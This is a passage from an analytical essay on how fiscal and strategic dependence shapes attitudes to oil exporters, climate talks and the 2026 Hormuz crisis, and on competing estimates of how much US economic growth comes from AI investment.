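A rentier state has a government that lives on income from a natural resource instead of taxing its citizens. A rent, in this sense, is what an owner earns above the cost of production. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, the rent is $60. Foreign buyers pay the rent, the government takes most of it, and very few citizens have to work to earn it. The economist Hossein Mahdavy used the term "rentier state" in 1970 to describe Iran under the shah, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani applied it to Arab oil producers in a 1987 book.

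Most governments depend on taxes, and taxpayers can ask for something in return. A rentier state can use its oil income to provide jobs, cheap petrol and free health care, so citizens have less reason to ask how it spends the money and less power to withhold any. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this ten years later, after following individual countries over much longer periods. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their oil income grew.

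Whichever side is right about democracy, it is difficult to make oil disreputable in a rentier state. A teacher in Baghdad who thinks oil is shameful still depends on oil revenue for a salary, whereas a Chinese smoker can give up cigarettes without losing one. Losing oil revenue would also leave the government with a budget gap and force it to start taxing people who have never agreed to pay.

### How much exporters' budgets rely on oil and gas

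The table gives rounded shares for about 2024. The last column shows how much the government's other revenue would have to grow to replace all its oil and gas income.

| Country | Oil and gas share of government revenue | Growth needed in other revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | about 90% | 10 times |
| Saudi Arabia | about 60% | 2.5 times |
| Russia (federal budget) | about 30% | 1.4 times |
| Norway | about 30% | 1.4 times |
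| Colombia | 10–15% | 1.1–1.2 times |

The share of government revenue that comes from oil and gas rises and falls with the oil price. Russia's was close to half in the early 2010s. Colombia's depends on whether the count includes dividends from Ecopetrol, the national oil company, and the royalties that go to regions. But the differences between countries are much larger than these uncertainties. Colombia could close the gap left by losing this revenue with one unpopular tax reform. Saudi Arabia has no personal income tax, and oil still funds most of its budget even though it tripled its value added tax to 15 per cent in 2020.

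The other two terms in the net fiscal stake, public costs and alternative revenue, also offset less of an exporter's oil revenue. An oil exporter pays for very little of the damage its oil causes, because foreigners burn most of the fuel and the warming is spread over the whole world, whereas a government that taxes cigarettes pays for some of the lung cancer. In Iraq, which has few other taxes to raise, the net stake is nearly as large as gross oil revenue.

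The war showed how exposed such a budget is. Nearly all of Iraq's oil exports leave from terminals near Basra, inside the Gulf. The tanker that moored at one of them on 24 April 2026 was only the second to arrive since the strait closed, according to a caption in *IEA Warns Hormuz Crisis Could Trigger First Global Oil Demand Contraction* (Schuler, 2026).

### Norway's fund and Colombia's halt to exploration

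Norway and Iraq each produced the equivalent of roughly 4 million barrels of oil a day before the war, counting Norway's gas, but their budgets are very different. This is partly because Norway shares the money among about an eighth as many people. Norway was also already a democracy with broad taxes when oil companies made their first big find there in 1969, and it kept those taxes.

Since the 1990s, Norway has put the state's net petroleum income into a fund that invests abroad. Under a rule adopted in 2001, the government should spend on average only the return it expects the fund to earn after inflation, which it now assumes is 3 per cent a year. The fund holds about 20 trillion kroner (roughly $2 trillion), and 3 per cent of that is 600 billion kroner. This is close to what the state takes from petroleum in an ordinary year, and the government could go on spending it if the last well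 closed tomorrow. Arthur Pountney's opium fund in Singapore worked on the same principle, but it never held more than a few years' opium revenue, while Norway's holds nearly thirty years' petroleum revenue. (Alaska has an oil fund too, which some people propose as a model for sharing the profits of AI.)

On this measure, Norway's net fiscal stake in future drilling is modest. If revenue were the main barrier to stigma, Norway should have been one of the first exporters to give up oil. But it still licenses new exploration, because the industry supports many well-paid jobs, particularly on the west coast, and because European customers want the gas. The fund has sold its shares in tobacco companies and in firms that rely heavily on coal, treating these products as too disreputable to invest in. Norwegians have not treated their own oil this way. In 2019 the fund began selling companies that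 only explore for and produce oil and gas, but the government said this was to reduce Norway's exposure to the oil price.

Oil provides a smaller share of government revenue in Colombia than in Norway, but Colombia is much poorer and has no comparable fund. Its president from 2022 to 2026, Gustavo Petro, condemned the industry more harshly than almost any other head of government. In his first speech to the UN General Assembly, he asked whether cocaine, coal or oil was the most poisonous for humanity. His government stopped awarding oil and gas exploration contracts, though companies could continue under existing ones. It also raised taxes on oil and coal companies, so for a while it collected more from the industry it was condemning.

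Norway kept looking for oil although it could afford to stop, and Colombia stopped before it had replaced the revenue, so neither government did what its geology or public finances would suggest. Dependence may still have limited how far Petro could go. He ended new exploration contracts, which would have produced revenue in the 2030s, but left alone the existing wells that funded his own government. Britain's smoking ban similarly exempts current smokers, who continue to pay excise.

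### The dispute over naming fossil fuels

Almost every government takes part in the annual UN climate conferences (COPs). COP decisions need consensus, so a few exporting countries can keep a phrase out of the text. For nearly thirty years, no decision named fossil fuels as a whole.

COP28, held in Dubai in December 2023, called on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". During the talks, the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, wrote to its members urging them to reject any text that targeted fossil fuels instead of emissions, evidently because he thought such wording could hurt them. The exporters eventually accepted a text with little force, which set no date for ending the use of oil and let each country choose its own contribution. In another paragraph, COP28 recognized that "transitional fuels", generally understood as natural gas, could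 help keep energy supplies secure.

At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, supporters of the phrase asked for a roadmap to carry it out, and more than 80 countries backed them. That is about 40 per cent of states, above Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of a third, but very few of these countries were critical to the issue. Health Policy Watch's *COP30 ends with plans to make more plans* reports that together they produced only 7 per cent of the world's fossil fuels.

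Export revenue explains only part of the opposition. Hindustan Times' *Negotiators in last-ditch bid for climate deal* cites an anonymous negotiator who said that China, India, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Russia had rejected the roadmap. China and India import most of their oil. The opponents argued that rich countries had caused most of the warming and should cut first, a fairness argument that a country can make whether or not it sells oil. Colombia sells oil, yet it had proposed the roadmap and drafted a letter in which about 30 countries refused to accept a deal without it.

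The final text left the roadmap out anyway. The Brazilian hosts promised to write one outside the formal negotiations (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025*, 2025).

### Santa Marta and the problem of lost revenue

Colombia and the Netherlands then organized a conference for governments that already wanted to move away from fossil fuels. It met in the Colombian port of Santa Marta from 24 to 29 April 2026, with 57 countries and more than 1,000 other participants, according to the organizers' report, *First International Conference on the Transition Away from Fossil Fuels* (Conference on Transitioning Away from Fossil Fuels, 2026). Ireland and small island states such as Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands took prominent roles. About 140 countries did not take part, including the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia.

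The participants could discuss money more openly than is usual at a COP because the most determined opponents were absent. *What Happened in Santa Marta?*, by IISD, a research institute that helped run the academic part of the meeting, reports warnings that a badly managed phase-out could put government budgets at risk. An IISD expert said there could be "no just transition without a plan for revenue replacement" in countries that depend on fossil fuels. Participants called for cheaper loans, debt relief and technical help for these countries.

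A new domestic tax could replace a government's lost oil revenue, but not the foreign currency that oil exports bring in. Oil exporters need dollars to pay foreign debts and import food and medicine. If Colombia replaced its oil revenue with a tax on Colombian shops, the treasury would have as many pesos as before, but the country would have fewer dollars. An IISD expert made a similar point about debt, saying that for many countries it will depend as much on earning foreign currency as on the budget. Singapore's officials had a simpler task when they planned for the end of opium revenue, because Malaya was also exporting large amounts of rubber and tin.

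The conference also discussed investor–state dispute settlement, a system in many trade and investment treaties that lets foreign companies take governments to international arbitration. Fossil fuel investors use it more than anyone else. A government that cancels an oil project may therefore both lose the tax revenue and owe the company compensation.

Participants at the Santa Marta meeting set up three working groups, on national roadmaps, trade and finance, and planned to meet again in 2027 with Tuvalu and Ireland as hosts. None made a binding commitment. In the same month, the United States awarded 74 new oil and gas exploration licences, by IISD's count.

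### The collapse at Antalya

COP31 met in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026 and ended without an overall agreement. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected to the last draft, which did not mention fossil fuels, so countries adopted no joint political statement, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

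Accounts differ on who was to blame. The New Indian Express' *COP-out* reports that Saudi Arabia and Russia opposed stronger language. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* cites sources in the Turkish presidency who said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade. The presidency had to explain a failed summit, so its account warrants some caution. If it is accurate, Saudi Arabia was willing to repeat language it already considered harmless.

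Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, also blame the EU. They write for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, and rely on unnamed negotiators. They report that the EU claimed 130 countries supported the roadmap, while groups containing more than 100 developing countries did not support it. The two counts can't both be right, since fewer than 200 countries take part. Some delegates said they could not accept any signal that would hurt their economies. One accused the EU of hypocrisy for seeking gas from Africa while asking others to give up fossil fuels.

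Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal* reports that the rejected draft did contain a goal for electricity to supply 35 per cent of the world's final energy use by 2035. A larger share for electricity means a smaller share for other energy, mostly oil, gas and coal. Governments seem to have found it easier to discuss replacing fossil fuels than to name them. This distinction makes sense for an exporter, because a target for electric cars doesn't label its main industry as something the world should get rid of.

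### Europe's gas crisis of 2022

Importing governments have been less consistent than exporters. Russia supplied more than 40 per cent of the EU's gas imports before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. As Russia cut its deliveries, European governments that had urged others to give up coal looked for fuel wherever they could find it.

Germany passed a law that July allowing coal and oil power stations to return from reserve. Robert Habeck, the Green economy minister, called burning more coal "bitter" but necessary. In December Germany opened its first terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which ships can carry from anywhere in the world, after about ten months' work. G7 leaders accepted public investment in gas as a temporary response to the crisis, a month after their ministers had promised to stop financing fossil fuel projects abroad. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which importing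 countries founded after the oil crisis of 1973–74, estimates that governments worldwide spent more than $1 trillion in 2022 on keeping fossil fuels cheap for consumers.

Concern about energy security protected fossil fuels in 2022 by changing what counted as responsible behaviour. A minister who reopened a coal plant could say that the alternative was a cold winter and a victory for Russia. Few voters wanted to dispute this, and even many who disliked coal did not. Yet Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, called his government's decision to burn more coal "bitter", which suggests that the norm against coal survived, since a government that saw nothing wrong with coal would not have expressed regret about using it.

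Europe's return to coal was also short, but the gas terminals will last longer than the emergency that justified them. According to Ember, an energy think tank, coal power in the EU rose by 7 per cent in 2022 and then fell by about a quarter in 2023. Besides the war, drought had contributed to the rise by reducing hydropower, as had the closure of many French nuclear reactors for repairs. Solar power grew by about a quarter in 2022, but from too low a level to fill the gap by itself.

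### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The war that began in February 2026 with an American and Israeli attack on Iran caused a larger shock. Before the war, ships carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day through the Strait of Hormuz, along with a fifth of the world's LNG. Asia bought about 80 per cent of that oil and nearly 90 per cent of the LNG.

By April the affected Gulf producers were pumping 14.4 million barrels a day less than before the war. North Sea crude averaged about $120 a barrel that month and briefly reached $144. Supply began to recover in mid-May, but the ceasefire between the United States and Iran broke down in July. Business Standard's *IEA slashes 2026 supply forecast as Hormuz reopening remains elusive* (2026) reports that attacks on tankers resumed and that Yemen's Houthi rebels began attacking ships in the Red Sea, which Saudi Arabia had been using to avoid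 the Strait of Hormuz. In August, flows through the strait averaged 7.6 million barrels a day, 13.1 million below the pre-war level, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S.-Iran Escalation to Delay Oil Flow Recovery Into Next Year, IEA Says* (2026).

Shafaq News' *IEA* (2026) reports that by November the world had lost 2.8 billion barrels of Gulf oil and 60 billion cubic metres of gas. The lost oil equals about 27 days of world consumption. The IEA expects countries to spend $1.6 trillion on imported oil and gas in 2026, a quarter more than in 2025.

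The shortage would have been worse without stocks and other suppliers. Thirty countries agreed in March to release 400 million barrels from their emergency reserves. The United States, Brazil, Canada, Kazakhstan and Venezuela sold more oil to customers that Gulf exporters could not reach. By October, for the first time since the war began, the world was producing more oil than it used, and stocks grew by 52 million barrels, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Erstmals wird weltweit mehr gekühlt als geheizt* (2026).

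### Whether countries went back to coal

Coal did not replace the missing gas in the first month of the Hormuz crisis, although many people had expected a repeat of 2022. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a think tank in Helsinki, looked at countries that publish electricity data almost immediately, including China, India, the United States and the EU. In March, their gas-fired generation was 4 per cent lower than a year earlier and their coal-fired generation was flat. Coal power rose 2 per cent in China, where coastal power companies switched from gas, and fell 3.5 per cent elsewhere. Hindustan Times' *Global fossil fuel power generation fell during Hormuz crisis* reports that wind and solar made up for the missing gas.

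CREA's explanation, given in Business Today's *Coal power generation fell in India since Hormuz closure* (2026), is that coal was already cheaper than gas in every market. Before the war, power companies were already running their coal plants as hard as they usefully could, and burned gas mainly when coal plants couldn't adjust their output quickly enough. They therefore had little extra coal power to switch to when gas prices rose. No country reopened a closed coal unit in March or postponed a closure.

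Later evidence is less encouraging for opponents of coal. The IEA had expected global coal demand to fall slightly in 2026, but its mid-year update forecast a rise of 1.2 per cent, to a record 8.94 billion tonnes (IEA, *Global coal demand set to increase this year amid Middle East conflict*, 2026). Europe, Japan, South Korea and China were all using more coal than it had expected. The IEA also forecast a 1.4 per cent rise in coal-fired electricity, according to The Jordan Times' *Coal-fired power generation rising globally on Mideast war* (2026).

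These findings are compatible. CREA measured one month, soon after the strait closed, while the IEA forecast a whole year in which gas remained scarce. The IEA's coal total also includes coal that China turns into chemicals, which high oil prices made more attractive. Some of the increase is unrelated to the war, because the IEA expected a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, to raise demand for air conditioning in India and Vietnam and reduce their hydropower. Coal did gain from the crisis, but a rise of about 1 per cent is small compared with the loss of so much gas.

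### Whether the crisis sped up renewables

The solar panels that helped in March were already installed when the war started. Countries had added about 510 gigawatts of solar and 160 of wind in 2025, enough to generate roughly 1,100 terawatt-hours a year. CREA calculates that this is twice what all the LNG that used to pass through Hormuz could produce. Clean power generation also grew by 887 terawatt-hours in 2025, while global electricity demand grew by 849, according to Ember figures in WTOP News' *Renewable energies overtook global electricity demand last year* (2026). The early data therefore show that renewables softened the shock, but they can't show that the shock led countries to build more renewables.

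There are signs that countries hit by the crisis have started to move away from oil. Between February and November, 25 countries announced new policies to run more of their economies on electricity. Imports of solar panels and batteries rose in affected parts of Asia and Africa, and sales of electric cars surged in some of the countries hit by the crisis. China's carbon dioxide emissions were down 1 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 as its oil consumption fell sharply (Myllyvirta, 2026, *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use*). Some of that drop in emissions may be temporary, since people also drive and fly less when fuel is expensive.

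The IEA's forecasts have changed less than its language. Its director, Fatih Birol, said the crisis was "turbocharging" electrification. But Evans (2026), in *IEA*, notes that the main scenarios in the agency's annual outlook, published that November, barely differ from the previous year's. In the central scenario, world oil demand levels off at about 103 million barrels a day by 2030 and then declines slowly. The agency added a scenario in which governments respond more strongly to the crisis, which lowers oil demand in 2035 by a little over 4 million barrels a day, or about 4 per cent. That would be a large loss for any single exporter, but most of the oil business would remain.

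### How strategic value can reverse

In both 2022 and 2026, importers wanted to avoid depending on fuel that an enemy could cut off. In 2022 this mostly led European governments to buy gas from other suppliers and burn more coal. In 2026 it also led governments to reduce their need for the fuel, because many more of them had an affordable alternative at home. The strategic value of oil and gas was an argument for them as long as a country could not run without them. Once it can, the risk to supplies that must pass Iranian missile batteries becomes an argument against them, which even officials who do not care about the climate can make.

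Something similar happened after 1973, when Arab producers restricted oil exports. France generated about 40 per cent of its electricity from oil and had little coal or gas of its own, so it built nuclear reactors and within fifteen years had almost stopped burning oil for power. The United States had enormous coal reserves, and President Carter encouraged power companies to use them. To make its supply more secure, each country turned to the energy it could best control.

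Switching to renewables can make importers dependent on China, which makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries. Birol warned that countries "must take care not to replace one dependency with another", in Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). Dependence on imported gas is more dangerous, however, because if deliveries stop, power stations close once the stored gas runs out. If China stopped delivering panels, those already installed would keep working for twenty years or more, giving the importer time to find another manufacturer. Solar power can replace gas in power stations and, with electric cars, a good deal of petrol, but it does little as yet for aircraft, cargo ships or the making of plastics.

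Oil exporters cannot stop importers from buying less of their oil. The IEA examined an extreme case in which shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stays risky for years. Importers use less oil and buy more of it elsewhere, while Gulf producers build pipelines around the strait. The oil that has to pass through the strait falls from 20 million barrels a day to 8.5 million in 2030 and less than 2 million by 2035. The Middle East would still be the world's largest oil-exporting region, according to Anews' *Hormuz supply shock reshaping how countries meet their energy needs* (2026). But Iraq, which relies on the strait far more than Saudi Arabia does, could lose much of its revenue because of decisions by importers such as Japan and India, whatever Iraqis think of oil.

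A fuel can lose its strategic value without becoming stigmatized. A government that replaces gas because it is unreliable may go back if supplies become safe. According to IntelliNews' *Iran war switches energy investment priorities from climate to security* (2026), the IEA's survey of energy investment shows that security has pushed climate goals down the list of priorities. Still, this loss of value removes one of the best reasons officials had for resisting campaigners. Blondeel and colleagues' account of the campaign against fossil fuel subsidies suggests that campaigners may then gain ground, since that campaign made progress once economic officials wanted the same thing as environmental groups. Some governments at Santa Marta were already combining the security and climate arguments, presenting the move away from fossil fuels as a way to escape price shocks and foreign pressure.

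### Countries that expanded production

In countries with their own oil and gas, concern for energy security can favour more drilling. Four months after Santa Marta, Colombia had a new president, Abelardo de la Espriella. At his inauguration he called energy security "a matter of national sovereignty" and promised to revive oil and gas. He also said he believed in the energy transition, as long as Colombia built it "from self-sufficiency and not from dependence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Colombia's new president backs oil and gas, a policy shift* (2026). On 25 September he announced that his government was fully reopening exploration, including fracking, which extracts oil and gas by breaking rock with pressurized water, sand and chemicals.

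His argument had some force. Colombia imported 3 per cent of the natural gas it used in 2023 and 31 per cent by the middle of 2026, as LM Neuquén's *Colombia* reports. Between 2023 and 2025, oil production fell 4 per cent, to 746,000 barrels a day, and foreign investment in mining and oil fell 34 per cent. Proven oil reserves were down to 2.02 billion barrels, about seven years' production.

Petro's halt to new contracts probably caused little of the gas shortage. Colombia's big offshore gas project, Sirius, is under a 2004 contract and should start producing in 2030, so an exploration contract that Petro refused to sign in 2023 is unlikely to have delivered gas by 2026. Investors' loss of confidence and the 580 attacks on oil facilities in 2025 may have done more immediate harm. But voters could see gas imports rising while their president condemned drilling, which made it easy to connect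 the two.

De la Espriella has announced a return to fracking but may find it hard to carry out. MercoPress' *De la Espriella anuncia la reapertura de la exploración petrolera en Colombia* (2026) explains that the announcement does not itself change the law, and that the government would first have to undo the cancellation of pilot projects and get past regulatory and court restrictions. Some of the changes also need approval from a divided Congress, where Petro's party will oppose them.

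The United States, the world's largest oil producer, had even less reason to treat the crisis as an argument against oil, because its exporters gained customers when the Gulf lost them. The 74 licences it awarded in April are small in themselves, since burning their entire expected yield would release 35.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about a thousandth of annual global emissions. In Asia, countries that import oil and gas but have plenty of coal may keep their coal plants longer as insurance. The IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* quotes Birol as saying that countries were turning to domestic resources, from renewables and nuclear to "coal, oil and gas, in some cases".

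Peace could also weaken the security case against imported fuel. In August the IEA expected that, if the fighting eased, world oil supply would exceed demand by 4.6 million barrels a day in 2027. That surplus would make oil cheap again. Gulf producers and their neighbours are building or considering about $40 billion of pipelines that could carry another 7 million barrels a day around the strait, and they will want long-term customers to pay for them.

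## How much US economic growth depends on AI

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest in a year, and President Trump told reporters that the country was "doing unbelievably well". *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment rose by 37.4 per cent. A president who takes credit for such growth has a reason to protect the industry behind it, regardless of how much tax it pays. But economists' estimates of how much of the growth comes from AI range from nearly all of it to almost none.

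### What the administration claims

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, wrote in May that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". He said AI had accounted for 75 per cent of growth in the first quarter, and that economic growth was popular even if AI was not. *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026) reports that he had made a similar argument to lawmakers while he was still the president's adviser.

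According to the economist Paul Krugman, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and other officials had begun claiming that AI would end inflation by reducing costs and eliminate the budget deficit by generating enormous growth. Both outcomes depend on AI making workers much more productive, which is separate from the money companies are now spending on data centres. Bessent may turn out to be right in the long run, but *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds only small effects on productivity so far. It also finds that demand from data centres has raised the price of memory chips and other goods enough to increase overall inflation.

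Krugman (2026), in *Why Is Trump Still Boosting AI?*, accepts that the AI boom matters to Trump and uses this to explain why Trump opposes regulating an unpopular industry. Tariffs had failed to produce the factory jobs Trump promised, and the war with Iran had pushed diesel above $6 a gallon. AI was still supporting investment and share prices, so Krugman argues that Trump "needs" the boom. Krugman, a fierce critic of Trump, infers this motive from the state of the economy. He also mentions Trump's confidence in his own judgement and his family's financial interests in AI, so growth may be only part of the explanation.

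### What a data centre adds to GDP

GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians usually calculate it by adding together exports and spending by households, businesses and government, then subtracting imports. They subtract imports because the spending totals include goods that other countries made.

Suppose a company builds a data centre in Texas for 100. It spends 75 on chips and servers from Asia and 25 on American builders, cement and cables. Investment rises by 100 and imports rise by 75:

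Change in GDP = 100 − 75 = 25

The foreign equipment neither raises nor lowers GDP, because it enters the calculation twice with opposite signs.

Growth depends on how much spending changes from one year to the next. If the company builds an identical data centre the following year, just as many builders have work, but AI adds nothing to growth. To add another 25, the company would have to spend 200. If it instead builds nothing, GDP falls by 25. AI's contribution to growth can therefore fade even if nobody restricts the industry, because companies increase their spending more slowly.

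### Furman's simulation

The example assumes that the rest of the economy would have been the same without the data centre. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised Barack Obama, dropped that assumption in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). He used FRB/US, a model that the Federal Reserve's staff have used for forecasting since 1996.

Furman first estimated how far spending on computers, communications equipment and data centre construction had risen above its 2015–2022 trend. The excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 per cent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75 per cent of it went on imports, with shares of about 90 per cent for computers and 10 per cent for construction. He then ran the model with and without the extra spending, and again with the rise in AI-related share prices included.

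| Scenario | Effect on GDP | Effect on unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 point |
| Data centres and share gains, third quarter of 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 point |
| Data centres alone, extra spending steady at 1.6% of GDP, end of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 point |
| Data centres alone, extra spending growing by 0.5% of GDP a year, end of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 point |

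These effects are on the size of the economy and built up over more than two years. An increase of 0.6 per cent spread evenly since mid-2024 would add only about a quarter of a percentage point to growth each year.

If the data centre boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, the model would produce roughly the same effects in reverse, but faster. Growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. An economy growing at 2.2 per cent would still grow at about 1.7 per cent in the first year.

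The effect is small partly because, in the model, the Federal Reserve raises interest rates in response to extra demand from AI, which discourages housebuilding. It does so because the economy was already near full employment, with inflation above target. If AI spending fell, interest rates would fall too and some housebuilding would resume. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. Some of this decline may have other causes, such as tariffs, so it doesn't prove that AI displaced other investment.

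Furman describes his result as "just one model, not the definitive truth". He leaves out any productivity gains from AI, which he thinks are beginning to appear but are still small and debatable. The import share is also uncertain. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus. With Furman's import shares for computers and construction, that would mean about 63 per cent of the money goes abroad, so the data centre in the example would add 37 to GDP instead of 25. Furman thinks the true import share could be above 75 per cent, which would make the effect on GDP smaller.

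A more serious limitation is that people in his simulation form expectations from past patterns, whereas real investors could all change their minds about AI in the same week.

### How share prices affect growth

About half of the effect Furman finds comes from share prices. When prices rise, shareholders feel richer and spend a little of the gain, which economists call the wealth effect. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that a group of leading technology companies had added nearly $2.25 trillion to shareholders' wealth in 2025 by the end of July. Using conservative estimates of the wealth effect, it expected this to raise consumer spending by $63 billion to $112 billion over one to two years, or about 3 to 5 cents for each dollar of gains.

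Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch. The consultancy Capital Economics estimates that the wealth effect from share prices is adding about 0.5 percentage points to growth in 2026, and AI investment about 0.3. Its chief North America economist, Stephen Brown, expects that a 20 per cent fall in share prices would turn the 0.5-point boost into a drag of the same size. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* quotes him as predicting a sharp slowdown rather than a recession.

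The wealth effect makes growth unusually sensitive to public opinion. Stigma against smoking reduces tax revenue only as smokers quit, whereas share prices can fall as soon as investors expect restrictions, before any company cancels a data centre. After the Democrats' large gains in the November 2026 midterm elections, economists and investors expected data centres to become slower and more expensive to build. A president who depends on high share prices therefore has reason to oppose stigma early, while it threatens only future profits.

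### Why other estimates are so much larger

The most famous estimate also comes from Furman, who calculated in 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software was only 4 per cent of GDP in the first half of that year but accounted for 92 per cent of growth. Fortune (2025) reported his warning that the economy would probably still have grown without the AI boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower. The 92 per cent figure counts imported equipment in full and includes software and computers that companies would have bought anyway.

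AI's share of growth can also be large just because the rest of the economy is weak. If AI adds 1 percentage point to growth in a year, its share is 91 per cent when the economy grows by 1.1 per cent, but 29 per cent when it grows by 3.4 per cent. Growth was weak in early 2025, and companies were distorting the figures by rushing to import goods before new tariffs began. For the same six months, the investment firm PIMCO estimates that AI-related activity contributed about 0.5 percentage points to growth, after allowing for imports.

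Sacks's 75 per cent has the same problem. The economy grew by 2 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, and spending on information-processing equipment, software and research contributed 1.52 percentage points of that, or 76 per cent. But consumer spending contributed another 1.08 points, or 54 per cent, so the two together contributed 130 per cent of growth. Shares can add up to more than 100 per cent because other items, including imports, count as negative contributions. Sacks's measure also includes all business research, such as drug trials, whether or not it is related to AI.

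Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed a lower share of growth to AI, 39 per cent, for the first nine months of 2025. They counted equipment, software, research and data centre construction (Wells, 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*). One of them, Hannah Rubinton, says this is probably the maximum. *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*, in The Spokesman-Review, quotes her as saying, "It's not like AI is propping up the economy." The analyst Joseph Politano attributes about 0.2 percentage points of the 2.2 per cent growth in 2025 to AI spending, after subtracting imports. Goldman Sachs puts the contribution of AI investment to growth that year at "basically zero".

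More recent estimates are higher, mainly because they include the effect of rising share prices on consumer spending. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reports the one-third estimate from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics and explains it by technology companies' spending, data centre construction, and consumer spending by people whose shares have risen. Capital Economics also attributes about a third of growth to AI. It estimates that AI adds 0.3 percentage points through investment and 0.5 through the wealth effect, which together would be roughly a third of growth in a year like 2025.

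Barclays has published conflicting views. Goldstein's *The AI boom really isn't* reports that in October 2025 the bank's economists thought people were overstating the effect of data centre spending. According to finews' *Barclays Chief Strategist*, by August 2026 the chief market strategist of Barclays' private bank attributed 50 to 75 per cent of American growth to AI investment, "directly or indirectly". "Indirectly" could cover almost any spending that follows from the boom.

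| Estimate | Period | AI's contribution to growth | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman's 2025 calculation | First half of 2025 | 92% of growth | All information-processing equipment and software, with imports |
| PIMCO | First half of 2025 | About 0.5 points | AI-related activity, allowing for imports |
| St. Louis Fed economists | First nine months of 2025 | 39% of growth | Equipment, software, research and data centres |
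| Politano | 2025 | About 0.2 points | AI-related spending, without imports |
| Sacks | First quarter of 2026 | 75% of growth | Equipment, software and all business research, with imports |
| Oxford Economics | Mid-2026 | About a third of growth | Investment, construction and the wealth effect |

Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo estimates that AI-related investment added about 1.3 percentage points to US growth, even more than Capital Economics estimates (EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*). That equals the total extra data centre spending in Furman's simulation, which built up over more than two years, so Slok's figure probably includes imports.

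Estimates that subtract imports better measure what the United States would lose directly if companies stopped building AI infrastructure, while those that add the wealth effect better measure the whole boom. None of the simple shares of growth shows what would happen without AI, because they leave out the investment that lower interest rates would then encourage. As Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan Chase, says in the PYMNTS article, "You can't just take out AI and leave everything else unchanged."

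### Debt and the risk of a recession

Some economists think a bust would do far more damage than Furman's model predicts. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, has said the United States would "basically be in a recession right now without data centers" (Columbia Business School). This seems too strong, since much of the equipment is imported. His research on who pays for the data centres gives a better reason for concern.

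In 2025 five technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) spent over $400 billion on capital investment, about four times as much as in 2020. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the total to exceed $800 billion in 2026, more than the cash their businesses generate. The companies therefore need outside funding. According to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, they raised over $100 billion of new debt after spending began to exceed cash flow in late 2025, and some borrowing for data centres doesn't appear on their balance sheets.

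A technology company can, for example, rent a data centre from a separate company set up for the purpose instead of building one itself. The separate company borrows most of the construction cost from private lenders and expects to repay them from the rent. If the tenant leaves when the lease ends and the chips are out of date, the data centre may be worth less than the debt, and the lenders lose money. After a wave of such defaults, lenders may cut their lending to unrelated businesses, whereas a fall in share prices mostly makes shareholders poorer. IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres* describes one project linked to Meta that raised about $27 billion this way.

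By the summer of 2026, the price of insurance against a default by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, implied a roughly 50 per cent chance of default within five years. Pension funds and private credit firms hold many of the claims on data centres, so losses on them could spread well beyond technology companies.

Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks an AI bubble is probable and that its collapse could be considerably worse than the dot-com crash. He estimates that the industry has just under $300 billion in revenue and would need $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify the planned investment. In a discussion with Bernstein and Krugman, Furman replied that stock market busts alone have rarely caused recessions. He worried more that companies would use a recession to make AI-related layoffs permanent (IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of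 Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*).

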